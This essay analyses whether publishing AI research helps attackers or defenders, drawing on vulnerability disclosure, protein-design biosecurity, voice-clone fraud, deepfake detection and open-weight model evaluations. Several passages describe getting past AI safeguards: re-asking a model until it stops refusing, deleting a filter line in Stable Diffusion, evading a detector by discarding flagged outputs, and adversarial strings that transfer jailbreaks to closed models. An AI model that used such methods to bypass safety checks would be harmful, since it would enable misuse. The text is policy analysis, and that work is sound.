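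Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that the speed of making fixes was not what limited security for most systems. They cited a report by Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, that software makers had fixed about 97 percent of the flaws it found before the team's deadline. Glasswing's open-source results suggest that making fixes has since become a bottleneck too, at least where volunteers do the work.

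### More discovery, too little repair

AI has the opposite effect on the fourth premise, because it makes attackers more likely to find a flaw themselves. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck noted another case, in which the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic expects many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon.

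This evidence is suggestive but thin. The known rediscoveries come from people who fixed the flaws, and attackers would be unlikely to announce theirs. VulnCheck also treats the ledger's many duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat among Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of 442 publicly listed flaws that it credits to Anthropic.

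The case for disclosing a software flaw seems stronger when attackers are likely to find it anyway, because secrecy then protects less. But disclosure achieves less if nobody has time to make or install a patch, which weakens the case. The balance can therefore differ between flaws in two similar programs if one program has a paid security team and the other has a single volunteer.

Faster adversaries and slower defenders both make a head start less likely to succeed. In Commey's model, an unlimited head start succeeds with probability μ/(μ + λ_S), where μ is the defenders' rate and λ_S is the adversaries'. If both rates are 2 per year, the probability is one half. If AI then doubles the adversaries' rate and a shortage of maintainers halves the defenders', it falls to one fifth. Private warning remains sensible for serious flaws, but it achieves little unless somebody also pays for the repairs.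 Anthropic has partnered with an open-source foundation's project that helps maintainers process reports.

Glasswing is consistent with the framework, because Shevlane and Dafoe suggest releasing work in ways that favor defenders or circulating some tools only among scientists. Anthropic told maintainers about individual flaws before telling the public, and it gave the model that finds them to selected defenders first. Giving defenders the model first is the closer parallel to withholding GPT-2, except that Glasswing's partners could use the model to fix the same weaknesses it could exploit.

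### A biological weakness with a software patch

Like software, biology can sometimes have a timely patch. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has requested part of a known toxin or pathogen. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software missed. They did not make the proteins, so they could not say how many would have functioned.

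The team handled the discovery like a software flaw. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains in *When AI Meets Biology* that the project began in late 2023 and that the team worked confidentially with partners for ten months to develop tests and fixes. They distributed updates for the screening software and published only after companies had widely adopted them. Their reasoning about whom to tell was similar to the framework's. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they saw little point in excluding people who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within hours.

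Most of the software premises held reasonably well. There was a fix, though it took months instead of weeks, and a limited number of companies could install it for all their customers. But the fix was only partial. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four updated programs under harder conditions. Two performed well immediately, and the other two improved after further upgrades. The paper concluded that updated screening works against today's widely used design tools but would fail if future tools could design working proteins that barely resemble known ones.

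The update also could not help with orders that nobody screens. American screening requirements apply to federally funded work, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would make screening mandatory more broadly. Laboratories with their own synthesis machines can bypass the companies, as AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) discusses. An *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks American lawmakers to require screening for both orders and equipment. Better screening does not protect against a toxin that someone has already made.

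Perhaps for these reasons, the team did not publish everything even after the update. The update justified announcing that the weakness existed, but not giving everyone the means to look for another. The team put the sensitive data and code under managed access with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Researchers must state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Those approved sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. In software, by contrast, full details usually become public within months.

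Disclosure therefore helps when defenders can fix a weakness in time, which is true of some weaknesses in both fields. They can fix a gap in DNA screening or a flaw in a browser with a well-staffed development team. They have no timely fix for a virus without a treatment or for a flaw in a controller whose manufacturer has closed. The field is still a useful first guess, since flaws with a workable patch are much more common in software than in research on pathogens. But a researcher deciding whether to publish should ask who would make the repair, how long it would take, and who would be left without it.

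## Is AI misuse harder to defend against, and what have later researchers made of the claim?

Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish weaknesses in digital, physical and social systems. Digital systems are usually the easiest to repair at scale. They argue that AI misuse more often exploits social systems, because AI automates activities that normally take human intelligence. A program that writes, talks or plays poker like a person can take a person's place on social media, the telephone or a gambling site. The weakness may be an ordinary social habit that people would find hard to change.

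### Trusting a familiar voice

Their main example is a fraud from March 2019. The head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed was his boss, the chief executive of the firm's German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within an hour. *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (The Wall Street Journal, 2019) reported that he recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. He later called the request "rather strange", the South China Morning Post reported, but the voice was so lifelike that he felt he had to comply.

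The thieves called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, then called a third time to ask for another payment. By then he was suspicious, because the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, and he did not pay again. According to Vice, he phoned his boss directly, and while he was on the line with him, the fake boss was demanding to speak to him.

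The thieves exploited the habit of treating a voice as proof of identity. Nobody can patch that habit, and few people would want to, since it is useful every day, but a company can stop relying on it for payments. If the firm had required a call back to a known number before any transfer, the check that exposed the second request would probably have exposed the first. This remedy is simple but hard to spread, because every company has to adopt it separately and employees have to apply it to someone who sounds like an impatient boss. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for such remedies, and claim only that these weaknesses are harder to patch on average than software flaws.

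The case is weaker evidence about publishing research. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, believed that the thieves had used commercial voice software. He tried one such product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. Investigators identified no suspects, so his explanation remains a guess. If he was right, the thieves needed a product, not a research paper, although the product's makers may have learned from published research.

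The FBI now counts AI-related fraud separately. For 2025 it recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses across all kinds of AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The closest category to the 2019 case is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, sometimes backing up an email with a cloned voice. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports about $30 million in AI-related losses in this category. That is about 1 percent of the $3 billion in total losses from business email compromise that IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, reports for that year.

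The true share could be much higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI acknowledged its AI figures might be too low. Victims who never realize a voice was fake can't report it as AI fraud. But the low share may also mean that criminals still do very well with ordinary emails.

Listening more carefully is not much of a defense against cloned voices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people mistook them for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Some AI researchers had proposed simply warning society that it would see more fake content. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information as well. In computer security, people often defend disclosure because it lets users decide for themselves, but this is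 less empowering if users have no good way to solve the problem.

The argument from social habits covers a smaller part of AI misuse than it did in 2020. Models like the one in Project Glasswing find flaws in software, which programmers can patch if they have the time. Biological misuse concerns physical systems, where the outlook for defenders is worse. Bengio and colleagues cite a RAND study suggesting that biology already favors attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

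### Detecting what AI has made

Researchers who release a generative model often point out that defenders can use it to build a detector. Zellers's team said this of Grover, but they also found that when they filtered Grover's articles through the detector first, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Detection improved again only after they trained the detector on many of these articles, which Shevlane and Dafoe compare to a vaccine.

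Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of machine-written articles. An attacker with a copy of it generates 1,000 articles, throws away the 900 it flags and posts the other 100. A platform that runs the same detector will catch none of them. Generating the extra articles takes the attacker very little effort. The platform can retrain its detector, but it first has to collect many of the surviving articles and recognize them as machine-written. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reason not to make detectors freely available, although withholding them also leaves small forums that can't build their own without one.

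Even an accurate detector may be impractical. To catch a cloned voice, a company might have to monitor its calls, pay for a lot of computing power and put up with false alarms. Suppose 10 out of a million calls use a cloned voice, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one genuine call in a thousand. About 1,000 of its 1,009 alarms would be false, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

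Later evidence mostly supports this pessimism. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which detectors for deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, performed about 50 percent worse on real-world examples than on standard test collections. In another study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7 to 21.6 percent, so people still missed most of them. Labels may not help much even when people believe them. In a 2025 experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

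An alternative is watermarking, in which a developer builds a hidden signature into everything a model produces so that software can detect it. Bengio and colleagues call this promising, but warn that skilled people can remove a watermark or deceive the software that checks for it. The problem is worse with open-weight models, because whoever downloads one also controls the code that runs it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues note that users could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Watermarks have the same weakness if a separate piece of code adds them.

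It may be easier to mark what is genuine. A camera can sign each recording when it is made, so that viewers can treat unsigned recordings with more caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, combining such measures is more reliable than using any one of them.

Detection hardly helps against some kinds of misuse. A fake sexual image of a real person harms that person even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite estimated that 96 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic.

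### Who would have had the knowledge anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe concede that some governments may be able to do research like the GPT-2 work on their own, but they object to considering only the most capable attackers. Few attackers, even among those who could rebuild a model from a paper, could have come up with the original idea.

Defenders are better placed when the misuse happens on a platform such as Facebook, because the defender is then a company with many AI researchers and a large security budget. Shevlane and Dafoe think such a company is the most likely to make the discovery itself. Publication would then mainly inform attackers, since the platform would have learned of the discovery anyway.

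This reasoning works for large platforms but not for every defender. The energy firm had no AI researchers, and neither do the schools whose pupils use "nudify" apps to make sexual images of classmates. Such defenders would not make the discoveries themselves and probably would not read the published research either, so they depend on someone else to turn it into a usable defense.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how soon powerful models become available to everyone. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

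In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also used a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The models' safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

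The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

Attackers get these capabilities when another developer publishes the weights, so the lag does not measure what they could discover for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework leaves out this route. A single company may conclude that withholding its model gains only a few months, but the whole field could lengthen the delay if open-weight developers also held back their most dangerous models. In Commey's terms, a wait of 4 to 7 months is a rate of about 1.7 to 3 per year, all of it from competitors' releases.

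The lag also doesn't measure how much damage attackers do. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests covered only cyber capabilities, and AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautions against treating this as evidence of safety. With a lag of a few months, attackers may not have had the strongest models for long.

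From these three arguments, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication has a negative security value in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not claim that this holds for most AI research. They also conclude, more weakly, that the security value of publication at least appears lower in AI than in computer security, which could be true even if publication usually helped defenders in both fields.

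### What later researchers took from the paper

Seger and colleagues applied the framework to open-weight models in 2023 and argued that some highly capable models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They attribute to Shevlane and Dafoe the tentative conclusion that open publication will favor attackers more as models grow in capability and complexity. The 2020 paper does not contain that conclusion. Shevlane and Dafoe write that more powerful technology would create new ways to cause harm and that publication norms should be able to adapt to it. This does not imply a shift toward attackers, since better models could help defenders just as much.

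The claim therefore has to rest on Seger and colleagues' own reasons. People who download a model can remove its safeguards or train it further on dangerous material. Developers often don't understand a model well enough to find the source of a fault, and when they do produce a fix, they can't make anyone install it.

Their point about installation adds incentives to the framework. A person who updates her browser protects herself, but a safety update to an AI model often removes one of the model's abilities. Users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version, and attackers have the strongest reason. Fixes to open-weight models are therefore hard to propagate partly because of incentives, which a more convenient update system would not change.

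In their section on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues cite the 2020 paper to support the claim that releasing weights lets more people study a model, test it for vulnerabilities and improve it. Shevlane and Dafoe do discuss this benefit, but mainly to consider whether it outweighs the help to attackers. The other source for the claim is a US government article urging people to remember the lessons of open-source software, and Shevlane and Dafoe warned about borrowing lessons from software in this way. Bengio and colleagues also cite the paper in their section on resilience, among works on how to steer the offense-defense balance toward safety, which they consider an open question.

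### Marginal risk or a rule for the whole field?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Shevlane and Dafoe for the point that the balance between attackers and defenders can be unstable. But they judge releases differently, by marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already pose.

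Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defenses. She then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show an increase in risk by itself.

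Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people who had not consented. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for amateurs to produce, and people could adapt a model to depict a specific person. Withdrawing the models is no longer realistic because they run on ordinary laptops. Kapoor and colleagues see more hope in acting against specially adapted models and against the platforms where people share the images.

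The result for software flaws depended on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not change the balance dramatically. The large jumps that AISI observed in April 2026 put the second assumption in doubt, so the same method could give a different answer today.

Judging a model by its marginal risk conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's rule for the whole field, which is to ignore what others have published or will publish. There is a good case for using marginal risk. If a model only repeats what anyone can find in an encyclopedia, withholding it prevents no attacks and deprives honest users of its benefits. A developer also can't recall models that others have already released, so it seems odd to make release decisions as if those models didn't exist.

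The drawback is that every release changes the baseline for the next one. If ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by 10 percent, together they raise it by about 160 percent. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound into a large total.

Assessors could resolve part of the conflict by comparing every new model with what was available in one fixed year, which would show how much the risk has grown in total. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for this by allowing other baselines, including hypothetical ones. But a fixed baseline does not settle whether the developer of the tenth model should hold back when the other nine are already public. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method neither weighs risks against benefits nor makes developers coordinate.

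In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to consider the family of models a project is likely to lead to, not only the limitations of the first one. Their example is research on image generation, which others later used to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Someone who assessed only the first crude image generators might have found almost no marginal risk.

### Structured access

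In 2022 Shevlane proposed that developers let people use AI models without giving them copies, an approach he called structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and users send it requests over the internet. OpenAI offered GPT-4 only in this way.

Structured access restores some of the advantages that make disclosure work for software. The developer can watch for misuse, block an abusive user or correct a fault for everyone at once, much as a website's owner can. Attackers can't delete the safety filter or keep using an old version. Defenders keep some of the benefit of publication because they can still test the model and use it to build detectors.

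Structured access has a downside for researchers, because those who study how a model works internally, or how it behaves after further training, often need its weights. Seger and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers special access, with more freedom to modify the model. But if the developer chooses the researchers, it may favor those least likely to embarrass it. Structured access also leaves a great deal of power with a few companies, which decide what everyone else may do with the technology.

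Keeping a model closed also gives imperfect protection against misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users can get around their safeguards. Someone could also steal the weights. Open models from other developers can weaken a closed model's safeguards too. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.
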